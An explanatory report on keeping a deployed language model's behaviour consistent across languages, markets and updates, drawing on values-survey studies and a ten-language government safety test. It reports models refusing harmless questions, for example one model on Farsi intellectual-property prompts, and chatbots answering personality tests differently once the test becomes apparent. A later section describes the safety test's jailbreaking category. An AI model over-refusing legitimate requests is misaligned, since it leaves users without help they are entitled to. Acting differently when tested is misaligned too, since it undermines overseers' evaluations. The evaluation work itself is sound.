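# Keeping a deployed language model's behaviour consistent across languages, markets and model updates

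## What consistent behaviour means for a deployed model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A *deployed model* is a language model in a product that people use, together with the company's instructions and settings. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are general assistants of this kind. Banks, shops and software firms also pay for access to such models and build their own assistants with them. A company that offers one assistant in many countries usually wants it to be as frank in Portuguese as in English, and as careful after an update as before.

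A model doesn't automatically behave consistently across languages. In *Claude's values across models and languages*, Anthropic found that Claude's answers lean towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and towards rigour in English and Russian. These are *expressed values*, meaning priorities that a reader can see in the answers, which may or may not reflect any values the model holds inwardly.

Suppose a woman in Berlin wants to borrow €80,000 to open a bakery. She pastes her business plan into an assistant and asks for feedback. The plan assumes 200 customers a day from the first week and sets aside no money for slow months. A good answer points out both weaknesses and advises her not to sign the loan until she has dealt with them.

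### What decides the answer

Much of what she reads goes back to *pretraining*, when the developer trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The model picks up grammar and facts this way, and also habits of writing, such as how a consultant's report sounds or how people on a forum encourage each other. The amount and kind of text available differ between languages. Anthropic suggests that training a model to express consistent values may work better in languages with plenty of data, and that the model may express different values in a language where professional writing makes up more of the data. These are guesses, and the company admits that it doesn't yet know which properties of the data are responsible.

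After pretraining alone, a model continues whatever text it is given. Given a business plan, it might write another page of the plan. The later stages of training, called *post-training*, turn the model into an assistant with a particular manner and limits. OpenAI explains in its *Model Spec* (2025) that it trains its models further on conversations in which the model plays only the assistant. This stage strongly affects how readily the assistant praises, how often it warns and what it refuses.

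The Model Spec is a *behaviour specification*, a written statement of how a model should behave. Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution*. Both describe intended behaviour, which the models don't always follow. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI gives several reasons: training can lag behind a new version of the text, it can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it can't cover every situation that people bring.

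A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. In Claude's own apps, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it supplies up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises this prompt from time to time, but the revisions don't reach companies that connect their own products to Claude through its programming interface. Those companies write their own prompts. Two products can therefore run on the same model and behave differently, and a product's behaviour can change when its prompt is revised, even if nobody has retrained the model.

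System prompts tend to be much shorter than the documents used in post-training. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that the constitution Anthropic uses in training is over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. Length is a poor guide to influence, though, because a single line in a system prompt can affect every answer a product gives.

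A system prompt can also affect users in ways its author never considered. Anthropic gives the example of a company whose system prompt requires formal English and no casual language, and a user who writes in French. The company may have wanted English in every case, or it may have wanted formality and forgotten that some customers don't write in English. If the rest of the prompt doesn't resolve this, Anthropic suggests a formal answer in both languages. A company that uses one prompt in ten countries is likely to find more of these gaps.

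The answer also depends on the conversation. If the baker writes that she has dreamt of this for years, the answer will probably be gentler than if she uploads the file without comment. Her earlier messages and any preferences the product has stored about her also affect it. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may cut off older messages in long conversations, and that the user may not know.

Finally, a company may run filters or extra rules in one market, for instance to comply with a local law. OpenAI points out that users interact with a whole system, which includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement as well as the model. This matters when investigating a difference, because if a filter blocks the baker's question in one country, retraining the model won't fix it.

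### Two languages, two versions, two markets

People who complain that an assistant is "inconsistent" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own test.

The comparison between languages keeps the model version, the system prompt and the country fixed. Suppose three people in Berlin submit the bakery plan, one in English, one in Hindi and one in Russian. The Russian answer might open with the missing reserve while the Hindi answer opens with congratulations. A test question written in several languages with the same meaning in each is a *parallel item*, and *cross-language consistency* is how far the model gives equivalent answers to such items. Anthropic gives nearly the same example, with one business plan assessed in Hindi and in Russian, and notes that the two owners may form different impressions of how good it is.

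To compare versions, a tester sends the same words in the same language to the old model and the new one. The assistant might advise the baker to wait in March, then in June, after an update, call her plan exciting and help her fill in the loan form. An unplanned change like this in a product's behaviour, whether over time or from one model version to the next, is called *drift*. Other changes are intentional. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025), so a sixteen-year-old's answers should differ afterwards. Companies that build on someone else's model can often postpone the comparison by staying on a *pinned version*, a fixed release that they keep using until the supplier retires it. They then have to compare it with its replacement.

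A comparison across markets keeps the language and model version the same and changes only the country. A baker in Madrid and a baker in Mexico City both write in Spanish. The model's answers to them should differ on tax, food permits and currency. Deliberately adapting a product to one country's language, law or customs is called *localisation*. Even the verdict may differ for a good reason, if 200 customers a day is plausible on one street and unrealistic on the other. But it would be a fault if the Mexican answer failed to mention the missing reserve because a local team had added an instruction to encourage small businesses. OpenAI draws roughly the same line in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which allows localisation to affect tone but not the substance or balance of facts.

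In real products, language, market and model version tend to vary together. If a company compares an English answer given in London in March with a Spanish answer given in Mexico in June, the two differ in language, market and quite possibly model version. The company may well find a difference in behaviour, but it won't know which of these caused it, so it won't know what to fix.

### Four kinds of difference

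If the company compares two answers to the bakery question and they don't match, how much that matters depends on what is different.

| Kind of difference | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and courtesy | "You may wish to look again at the sales forecast." | "Your sales forecast is too high." |
| Emphasis | Opens with the missing reserve | Praises the recipes for three paragraphs and mentions the reserve in the last line |
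| Substance | Warns about the reserve and advises against signing | Contains no warning and calls the plan ready for the bank |
| Refusal | Gives full feedback | Declines to comment on financial matters and suggests an adviser |

Substance covers the facts in the answer, the risks it mentions and the verdict it reaches. When the facts of the case are the same, a difference in substance is the easiest to call a fault, because one of the two bakers is about to borrow money on worse advice. A refusal can also be partial, which is easy to miss. For example, an answer may discuss the logo and the opening hours at length but never mention the loan, and a tester who counts only outright refusals will score it as helpful.

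Differences in emphasis are the hardest to judge. Both answers in the second row contain the warning, so both would pass a checklist, but a busy reader may still finish one of them believing that the plan is fine. One way to decide whether the difference matters is to ask what a reasonable person would do after reading each answer. If one baker would postpone the loan and the other would sign, the company should probably treat the difference in emphasis as a difference in substance.

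Polite wording can also shift in meaning between languages. Only readers who recognise "You may wish to look again" as a polite correction will understand it to mean "this is wrong". Testers therefore need people who know the language well, because a literal translation back into English won't show how strong a phrase sounds to a native reader.

### What stays fixed and what may vary

Identical answers across languages would be a bad target even if a model could produce them. German has a formal and an informal "you", and Hindi has three levels, so anyone writing in either language must decide how much respect to show in a way that English doesn't require. A sentence that sounds brisk in one language can sound contemptuous in another, and an insulted reader may stop before reaching the information they need. Some of the variation between languages may just be the model following local conversational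 norms. Anthropic leaves open how much of this variation is desirable.

Consistent behaviour usually means that a model's character stays the same while its style adapts. Anthropic writes in the constitution that Claude's character and values should remain fundamentally stable while its tone and approach adapt to the context, as a person's do with different people. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't fully settle how Claude should behave across languages. The contexts Anthropic lists are kinds of task, such as creative writing and technical problems, and don't include languages. The constitution also describes warmth and directness as parts of Claude's character, so a warmer and less direct answer in Hindi could count as an adapted tone or as a changed character. Anthropic acknowledges that the constitution doesn't specify how such values should vary across languages.

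OpenAI's rules are more mechanical and help a little more with the baker's case. Users and developers can override OpenAI's defaults but not its hard rules. Context alone may shift a default about tone or style. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but only an explicit instruction can change them, and OpenAI says they "shouldn't quietly drift". Writing in Hindi is context, and it is hard to see how it could count as an explicit request for a kinder verdict. OpenAI also wants the assistant to act as a "firm sounding board" when someone asks for a critique of their ideas.

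The Model Spec also contains an example similar to the language test. Two students, Mike and Maria, submit the same proof, and OpenAI requires the same score for both. Unlike a name, a language does affect how an answer should sound, but it is as irrelevant to the verdict on a business plan as a name is to the score for a proof.

General principles like these still leave a company with choices, and it needs to make them before it looks at any results. Afterwards almost any difference will find a defender. The Hindi answers are softer? That's culture. The new version is blunter? Users wanted honesty. OpenAI makes a related case for publishing its rules, which is that a clear target helps people tell a bug from a feature. For the bakery plan the advance list could be quite short:

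- **Fixed:** the answer warns about the missing reserve and the sales forecast, and advises against signing yet.
- **Free to vary:** forms of address, the amount of praise, local tax and permits.
- **For somebody to decide:** how far down the page the first warning may come.

Scoring each answer against the list is also safer than scoring it by its distance from the English answer, which can itself be wrong or needlessly harsh. Agreement across languages doesn't show that the answers are good, since a model that overlooks the missing reserve in all twenty of its languages is perfectly consistent.

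### The noise floor

An assistant asked the same question twice in the same language will usually give two different answers. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. OpenAI describes the assistant's messages as "sampled from the language model" for this reason. An early draw can change the rest of the answer a good deal, because an answer that begins "This is a promising" will continue differently from one that begins "The main problem".

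The *noise floor* is how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly in the same language. A difference between languages, versions or markets counts as evidence only if it is larger than the noise floor.

The floor can be large. Suppose the assistant warns about the missing reserve in 70% of its English answers. The chance that exactly one of two random English answers includes the warning is then 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. So someone who asks once in English and once in Hindi, and finds the warning in only one answer, has seen a difference that is also common between two English answers.

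Collecting more answers reduces the gaps that arise by chance. If *p* is the share of answers with the warning and *n* is the number of answers in each batch, the gap between two batches from the same language has a standard deviation (its typical size) of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* is 0.7 and each batch has 20 answers, the standard deviation is about 14 percentage points, and 95% of such gaps will be smaller than about 28 points. With 200 answers in each batch, 95% will be smaller than about 9 points. If the warning appears in 70% of the English answers and 55% of the Hindi ones, the 15-point gap is within the range expected by chance with 20 answers per language, but is hard to attribute to chance with 200.

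Question wording and scoring add to the noise from the model's own randomness. Two English speakers would word the baker's question differently, and that alone can change the answers, so a careful tester also measures how much answers vary between paraphrases in one language. Few companies can pay people to read thousands of answers, so many use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's output. A judge can be inconsistent from one run to the next, or stricter in one language than in another. Repeating the scoring averages out the inconsistency but not the bias towards one language, which shows up only when fluent speakers check a sample of the scores.

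Some suppliers let customers reduce the randomness in a model's output. Repeated tests then give more similar answers, but they no longer reflect what users receive if the product runs with more randomness.

A gap above the noise floor is real but not necessarily important. With 10,000 answers on each side, even a two-point gap would exceed the floor. A gap of that size in how often answers open with a compliment can wait, but if it is in how often they include the warning about the reserve, two more bakers in every hundred don't hear about the problem before they sign.

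## A values questionnaire in eight European languages

Social scientists compare countries' values by asking people in each the same questions. A language model can answer the same questionnaires thousands of times, in any language it knows, so they are also an easy way to measure its consistency across languages. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) gave part of one such questionnaire to 32 models in eight European languages.

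The paper's title names two hypotheses about how a model answers the same question in different languages. A polyglot gives the same answer in every language, as a person who speaks several languages would. A multitude behaves as though it contained a separate model for each language, each with its own opinions. A company can learn a good deal about how a polyglot assistant behaves in Portuguese by checking it in English, but it has to check a multitude in every language.

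### The questions and their translations

The questions come from the European Values Study, a long-running survey that asks people across Europe about subjects such as work, family and politics. Labat and colleagues took the 2017 British questionnaire and the study's own translations into Czech, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. The published files sometimes matched a question with the wrong text or with none. The researchers repaired the matches partly with software and checked about 500 doubtful cases by hand, which left 142 of the 172 questions usable. For the test, they chose the 24 questions with five possible answers, usually ranging from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly".

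Human translation matters because a translation error can look the same as a real difference in the values a model expresses across languages. One statement in the survey is that it is humiliating to receive money without having to work for it. If a translation program turned "humiliating" into something closer to "awkward", a model might agree in that language and disagree in the other seven. It would do so every time, so repeating the question wouldn't expose the mistake. Labat and colleagues point out that most earlier multilingual tests used machine translation. Such tests can still find a language effect, but separating it from the effect of translation takes extra work. Amidei, Ferreira De Sá and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs*, found a "weak yet significant" variation in GPT-4o's answers to a personality test, and concluded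 that some of it came from the change of language and not from the translation.

Even well-translated questions aren't always equivalent. Five of the 24 questions name a country or its people, so the country changes along with the language. For example, the English version asks whether employers should prefer British people to immigrants when jobs are scarce, and the other versions name their own nationalities.

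### 5,760 versions of each question

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question can depend on details that no human respondent would care about. Labat and colleagues therefore presented each question with its five answers in all 120 possible orders. They labelled the answers with either letters or numbers, and ended the prompt with nothing, a space or a new line after the final colon. Each question therefore had 720 versions in each language and 5,760 across all eight.

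For each version, the researchers recorded the answer label to which the model assigned the highest probability, rather than having the model write a reply. This involves no random draw, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. The noise floor in this study is therefore the variation that comes from format.

Without such controls, a tester can easily mistake an effect of the questionnaire's layout for a cultural difference. If the French questionnaire lists "agree strongly" first and the German one lists it last, a model that tends to pick the first option will appear to hold different opinions in French and German.

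### Measuring agreement

The simplest of the study's measures is the share of a model's answers that go to its most frequent answer. A model that picked at random among five options would score about 20%. Labat and colleagues also group the answers into agree, neutral and disagree, since "agree" and "agree strongly" hardly contradict each other. Random picking then scores 40%, because two of the five options count as agreement. (The paper prints 35%, but its weakest models land just above 40%.)

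This share can't distinguish between the two hypotheses. A model that agrees in half of its answers and disagrees in the rest might always agree in four languages and always disagree in the other four, which would make it a perfect multitude. Or its answers might split evenly within every language, depending on the order of the options.

To tell these apart the researchers use *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain an answer is. If *p* is the share of each answer, entropy is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is 0 bits when the answer never changes and 1 bit when two answers are equally common. The *mutual information* between answer and language is the entropy of all the answers together minus the average entropy within each language:

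*I*(answer; language) = *H*(answer) − *H*(answer | language)

It measures how much knowing the language reduces uncertainty. It is 1 bit for the perfect multitude and 0 for the model whose answers change only with the order of options.

Another possible measure is the share of questions that a model answers identically in all its languages, but this can be low even when language has no effect on the answers. If a model independently gives its usual answer 90% of the time in each language, it gives that answer in all eight only 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. With twenty languages the figure is 12%. Eight repeats in English alone would also match only 43% of the time, so the score is hard to interpret without that comparison.

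The two ways of counting give very different results for the study's most consistent model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Both counts use the model's most frequent answer in each language on the three-point scale. According to the tallies that Labat and colleagues publish, this answer matches the model's usual answer to the question in 173 of the 192 combinations of question and language, or 90%. But the answer is the same in all eight languages on only 13 of the 24 questions, or 54%. On six of the other eleven, only one language differs. A company could truthfully report either percentage as the model's consistency.

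### What the models answered

Most of the models answered inconsistently even before differences between languages were considered. Only seven of the 32 gave their most frequent answer more than 40% of the time on the first ten questions, and Labat and colleagues asked only those seven the remaining 14 questions.

All seven models had been through post-training, which can have a very large effect. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 63% on the first ten questions with post-training and 28% without it. Without post-training, knowing the order of the options removed 0.93 bits of uncertainty about its answers, while knowing the language removed 0.015, so nearly everything that looked like an opinion was an effect of option order. Post-training doesn't guarantee steady answers, though. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored only 25% after it.

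Larger models also scored higher, at least on the five-point scale. Over all 24 questions, the Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 44% at 7 billion parameters to 59% at 72 billion. But when the researchers grouped the answers into three categories, the 7-billion model scored higher (69%) than the 32-billion one (64%). Some of the apparent gain from size came only from choosing more consistently between "agree" and "agree strongly".

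Among the seven models that passed, knowing the language removed between 0.19 and 0.35 bits of uncertainty about the answer on average. Knowing the order of the options removed between 0.21 and 0.26 bits, which was slightly more than language in four of the seven models. Labat and colleagues rank language first after adjusting for there being 120 orders and only eight languages. Some adjustment is fair, because dividing the answers into 120 small groups makes any variable look more informative than it is. But language ranks first only with the adjustment, and it accounts for a minority of the variation with or without it.

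Results differ widely between questions, which the averages do not show. The table gives the number of languages, out of eight, in which each answer was the most frequent.

| Statement | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| When jobs are scarce, men have more right to a job than women | 8 disagree | 8 disagree |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples | 8 agree | 8 agree |
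| When jobs are scarce, employers should prefer nationals to immigrants | 7 agree, 1 disagree | 1 agree, 7 disagree |
| It is humiliating to receive money without working for it | 8 agree | 2 agree, 6 neutral |
| You need a job to develop your talents fully | 7 agree, 1 disagree | 3 agree, 4 neutral, 1 disagree |
| Work should always come before spare time | 2 agree, 3 neutral, 3 disagree | 3 neutral, 5 disagree |

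The statement about men's right to a job most strongly supports the polyglot hypothesis, since all seven models disagreed with it in all eight languages. Models agreed with the statement about same-sex parents in 55 of the 56 combinations of model and language. The multitude hypothesis has the most support on questions about work and family. Language made the most difference to answers on whether people need a job to develop, whether work comes before leisure, whether having children is a duty to society, and whether adult children must care for sick parents. Labat and colleagues conclude that neither hypothesis holds in general, and that a model can behave like a polyglot on some questions and a multitude on others.

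They also count the statements about immigrants and unearned money among the divisive ones, but the table suggests something different for these two models. Llama agrees in every language that unearned money is humiliating, and the two models take opposite sides on immigrants in at least six of the eight languages. A company that replaced one model with the other would change its assistant's answer in most of its languages, and a test of cross-language consistency alone would not detect the change.

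Labat and colleagues suggest that post-training explains why answers about gender and same-sex parents are so stable while answers about work are so unstable. Developers train models to avoid harm, and their guidelines for the people who rate answers usually cover discrimination, whereas a view on leisure harms nobody. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The obvious check would be to compare the same model's answers to each question before and after post-training, but the models answer too erratically before post-training for that.

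The 40% cutoff used to choose the seven models doesn't seem to have excluded any with firm but different opinions in each language. Such a model could have been cut because it would score low on the overall share, but language accounted for no more than 0.26 bits on the first ten questions in any of the excluded models.

### A shift that shows and a shift that matters

The 32 models are open-weight and mostly date from 2024, so they are some way behind the assistants that companies now deploy. An informal test in March 2026 checked for the same effect in four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Each model scored sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for their value to society, in four languages, with 20 samples each. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech were fairly stable. Homosexuality, abortion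 and premarital sex generally scored lower in Arabic, and religion scored higher.

In the larger study, the models' answers about same-sex parents hardly varied across eight European languages, but this agreement on homosexuality may not extend to Arabic. The two larger models varied more between languages than the smaller ones, though the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). A single score out of 100 is a crude measure, and it doesn't show whether a model would treat a person who asks for advice any differently.

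A study in *Royal Society Open Science* illustrates the problem of size. Digital Trends reports that researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave five chatbots a 60-statement questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, 30 times in each language. ChatGPT-4o averaged 4.74 out of 5 for open-mindedness in English and 4.81 in Mandarin.

Whether a gap of 0.07 is real depends on how much the score varies between runs. With 30 runs per language and a standard deviation of 0.1, 95% of chance gaps would be smaller than about 0.05, so 0.07 would count as a detectable shift. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the limit would be about 0.10, and a gap of 0.07 could not be distinguished from chance variation.

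More runs can't show whether the gap is large enough to matter. Each trait has twelve statements, so a difference of 0.07 in the average is less than one step on one statement, such as a move from "agree" to "agree strongly". Both scores are close to the maximum. DeepSeek-V3's score went in the other direction, from 4.83 in English to 4.81 in Mandarin. It seems very unlikely that a user would notice either difference.

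The study and Anthropic's findings on Claude both indicate that language has some effect. Digital Trends argues that they support each other, which makes the pattern "harder to dismiss as a one-off". But a shift of 0.07 in how a chatbot describes itself is very weak evidence that people get softer feedback in one language than in another.

### When the model won't answer

Another weakness of survey scores is that models sometimes decline to answer. Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, a global counterpart of the European study. She paid translators to put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, then asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in every language.

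On many borderline questions, the models refused one or two times out of three in English. They also refused in French and, less often, in Spanish, but generally not in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese. One question that models often refuse is whether people who dress or act as the opposite sex deserve the same treatment as anyone else. When they do answer, they typically agree strongly.

How a tester counts refusals like these can reverse a result. Suppose a model gets 100 requests each in English and Hindi. In English it refuses 60 times and agrees 40 times, while in Hindi it agrees 70 times, disagrees 30 times and never refuses. If the tester leaves out refusals, agreement is 100% in English and 70% in Hindi. If the tester includes them, agreement in English falls to 40% and Hindi stays at 70%. Both calculations are correct, but they differ on which language has more agreement, so refusals need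 a separate column.

The March 2026 test produced an extreme case of this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 Hindi requests, and in the other languages it gave almost every topic a score between 60 and 70. If Hindi is left out, the model looks very steady. The method Labat and colleagues used has the opposite problem. It compares only the probabilities of the answer labels, so it can't record a refusal, and a model that would decline to answer in conversation is still assigned an opinion.

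Piper found that, overall, answers differed surprisingly little between languages. One possible reason she gives, at least for Claude, is that Sonnet 4.5 reasoned in English in the chat window and then translated its final answer. Answers varied more when she asked open-ended questions than when she asked for agreement or disagreement. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance in Chinese, which counts against a cultural explanation. Piper warns against attributing to culture what is often random variation, and with only three answers per language it is hard to tell the two apart.

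### Do questionnaires predict behaviour?

The main objection to all of these tests is that a model's questionnaire answers may not match how it behaves when helping users. A model might agree strongly, in every language, that honest feedback is important, yet mention the baker's missing reserve only after three paragraphs of praise when it replies in Hindi.

A fair amount of evidence supports the objection. Labat and colleagues themselves cite work which found that the most likely answer label sometimes differs from the answer a model gives when it writes freely. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) reports a mismatch between models' descriptions of themselves and their behaviour. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Big Five questionnaires suit language models. It concludes that these human frameworks give a misleading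 picture of them, and that evaluators need tests made for language models.

A model may also answer differently because it is taking a test. *Are AI chatbot 'personalities' in the eye of the beholder?* (Science News) describes an experiment in which chatbots' profiles became more agreeable and less neurotic after 20 questions. The researchers suspect that the answers shifted once it became apparent that this was a personality test. If so, a long questionnaire measures behaviour that a user who asks one question won't see.

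There is some evidence, however, that the traits measured by questionnaires also show to some extent in a chatbot's free writing. *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (Nautilus, 2026) reports on a German study in which seven chatbots filled in questionnaires and wrote short descriptions of themselves. Human readers could identify traits such as openness and conscientiousness from the texts, though not those related to narcissism. But these texts were self-descriptions, and the same traits may not show in a business plan or a complaint about a landlord.

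Researchers can test directly whether a model's questionnaire answers predict its behaviour. *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, describes researchers who compared models' test scores with their behaviour in real-world tasks before relying on the scores. A company could do the same for each of its languages, because a score that predicts behaviour in English may not predict it in Hindi. It could also study real conversations instead of a model's self-description, as Anthropic did when it labelled the values in 309,815 of them. Until someone has made such a comparison, a questionnaire is most useful for finding topics to examine more closely. Based on the European survey, a tester would examine work and family before gender equality.

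### Twelve open-ended prompts in six languages

*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta, 2026) tested open-ended writing instead. Baluta, a former language examiner for the US government, wrote 12 prompts in English and translated them herself into French, German, Italian, Romanian and Spanish. She sent each prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times per language with no system prompt, for 216 replies in total. The prompts included a request for help with a friend in distress, a paragraph about a rainy city and a question about how to honour a dead relative.

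French replies were the longest, averaging 266 words, and German replies the shortest, averaging 205. Length doesn't show whether the German replies left anything out, since French often needs more words for the same content. Baluta also calculated how many short strings of letters each reply shared with the English one. She acknowledges that this is a poor measure of agreement, because two replies can mean the same thing and share almost no spelling. French scored higher than German largely because it shares more vocabulary with English.

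Her own reading of the replies is more informative, because it picked up two things a multiple-choice survey would have missed. When asked how to honour a dead relative, Claude mentioned none of the Romanian Orthodox customs, such as *coliva*, a dish of sweetened wheat that mourners share. The advice was sound but could have come from a translated English page. The Romanian paragraph about rain, though, described umbrellas opening like mushrooms, an image she considers distinctly Romanian.

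Three replies per prompt in each language is a very small sample for conclusions of this kind. A model that asks for clarification half the time will, by chance, do so in all three replies in one language out of eight on average. Baluta found that all three German replies to an ambiguous prompt asked for clarification, and she attributes this to a German preference for precision. Piper's warning about cultural explanations applies here. Baluta was also the only rater, and a second might have caught a contradiction in her paper about the Spanish replies to that prompt. The results section says they resolved the ambiguity without mentioning it, while the discussion says they set out several interpretations and asked for more context.

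The difference that would matter most to a user came from the prompt about distress. Claude recommended professional help in all six languages but included a crisis line's telephone number only in German. Baluta doesn't report how many of the three German replies contained it. If the pattern held up in a larger test, it would be a difference in substance, and hard to fix. The number belongs to a service in Germany, so it is of little use to a German speaker in Vienna, and Spanish speakers live in some twenty countries with different services. To give the right number, the assistant has to know where the user is, which it can't tell from the language of the question.

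## A safety test in ten languages by government institutes

Sending a model the kinds of request that worry a company, and reading the answers, is a more direct check than a questionnaire. By February 2025 a group of government institutes had done this in ten languages, with requests about crime, privacy and copyright. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the group wanted to find out whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, and to make such tests more trustworthy.

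The institutes tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI, and Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Both models date from 2024 and companies now deploy far stronger ones, so the method matters more than the scores. The first summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that either model is safe to release. The full account, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), is most useful for its record of what went wrong in translation and scoring. It calls the models A and B without identifying which is which.

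### Choosing the prompts

The institutes took 699 prompts from three existing test sets, in five categories.

| Category | Prompts | An acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) | 251 | Keeps to the rules |
| Privacy | 148 | Doesn't help anyone expose private information |
| Intellectual property | 100 | Doesn't help with plagiarism or piracy |
| Violent crime | 100 | Doesn't encourage or enable violence |
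| Non-violent crime | 100 | Doesn't help with offences such as tax evasion |

Some of the prompts are harmless, so the test can also detect a model that is too cautious. In Farsi, for example, Model A often refused harmless questions about intellectual property.

Some languages got only part of the prompt set. Canada's institute describes translating 148 prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi, none of them from the jailbreaking category. Vij and colleagues nevertheless report "over 6,000" prompts, close to the 6,291 that nine translations of the whole set would produce.

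Uneven coverage like this can by itself create a difference in scores between languages. A model that gave acceptable answers to 90% of ordinary prompts and 50% of jailbreaking prompts in every language would score 76% on the full set and 90% on the Cantonese one. Vij and colleagues note that their headline figures may leave out languages with partial sets. A company with partial sets should compare two languages only on the prompts they share.

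### Translating and adapting them

The institutes combined machine and human translation, and native speakers checked the results. The translators had to leave computer code, numbers and people's names unchanged, and to keep technical terms in English unless the language had an official equivalent. The Cantonese translations needed heavy correction because the software kept producing Mandarin.

Some translation errors survived the checks. In one prompt, a request for help to "forge" handwriting was translated with *menyalin*, which means "copy", so the request was more innocent in Malay than in English. Another prompt told the model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish, but the Malay version of the prompt spelled it "Helo", as in Malay. The model refused because "Helo" isn't an English word. Both sentences read naturally in Malay, so a proofreader reading only the Malay could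 easily have missed the errors.

Names caused problems however the translators handled them. Names left in English made the prompts bilingual, which is especially awkward in Farsi because it runs from right to left. Vij and colleagues list these mixed prompts as a weakness of the exercise, although their own rule called for them. In Cantonese and Telugu, the models misread names spelled in the local script. Asked in Telugu about a pupil at Bunkyo High School in Japan, one model wrote about "Atmakur Kuvata Bank High School" and correctly declined to share private information, although it hadn't understood the question.

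A faithful translation can also fail to test what the original prompt was meant to test. The Cantonese prompts used Hong Kong's dialect and writing, but the annotator judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One copyright prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright expired in 2016, so under Canadian law there was no longer a violation for the model to refuse.

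Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation isn't enough, and that testers should adapt names, places and literary references to each language. Singapore's Malay team suggests agreeing in advance on a list of sensitive words, so that "forge" sounds equally bad in every language. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends having native speakers write test items from scratch, because translated English items can miss harms with no English counterpart.

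If every item is written separately and the Hindi items happen to be harder than the English ones, a lower Hindi score is not evidence that the model performs worse in Hindi. A company probably needs a shared core of carefully adapted parallel items for comparing languages, plus locally written items that it scores only against its own standards. Adaptation takes judgement even for the bakery plan. Converting €80,000 into rupees at the exchange rate might turn a modest loan into a very large one for a small Indian bakery, which could change the right advice.

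### Running the models

Singapore's institute ran the prompts through both models with Moonshot, an open-source testing tool. It ran the English set three times and the Japanese set twice, and judged the results consistent enough to use a single run per language for the analysis. Vij and colleagues don't report how much the repeated runs differed, so readers can't tell whether small gaps exceed the normal variation between runs.

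In Japan's test, the model that the team called Model 1 gave acceptable answers to privacy prompts 91.7% of the time in Japanese (44 of 48) and 89.6% in English (43 of 48). The team took this difference of one answer as a hint that the Japanese answers were slightly safer, but cautioned that the set of prompts was small.

Many of the answers weren't in the language of the question. One model replied to half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and to another 42% entirely in Mandarin. More than three quarters of one model's Telugu results were in English. In Japan's chapter, for some models, 62% of outputs on the crime, copyright and privacy prompts from one test set were in English. A Telugu score may therefore mostly describe English answers, which may be safer and more fluent but don't help someone who reads only Telugu.

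The Telugu annotator marked many answers as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for such cases during the exercise, and Vij and colleagues recommend further labels for invented facts, off-topic replies and mixed languages. Without such labels, a model could score well on safety in a language because it handles that language too poorly to produce harmful answers.

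### Acceptable answers by language and category

Human annotators accepted 85.1% of Model A's answers on average across the languages, and 73.7% of Model B's. No language fell below 80% for Model A or 60% for Model B. Most other languages scored slightly below English, and all stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. Japanese and Mandarin lagged, as did Kiswahili, so a large supply of training text doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

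Within these averages, scores varied widely by category. Protection of intellectual property was the strongest in most languages, and resistance to jailbreaking was the weakest in all of them. On the jailbreaking prompts, at least one model scored only about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, while in Mandarin the two models scored 65% and 67%. French averaged about one percentage point below English overall, but 8 to 10 points below it on jailbreaking. On privacy, however, English scored below each model's best other language, by about 8% for Model A and about 14% for Model B.

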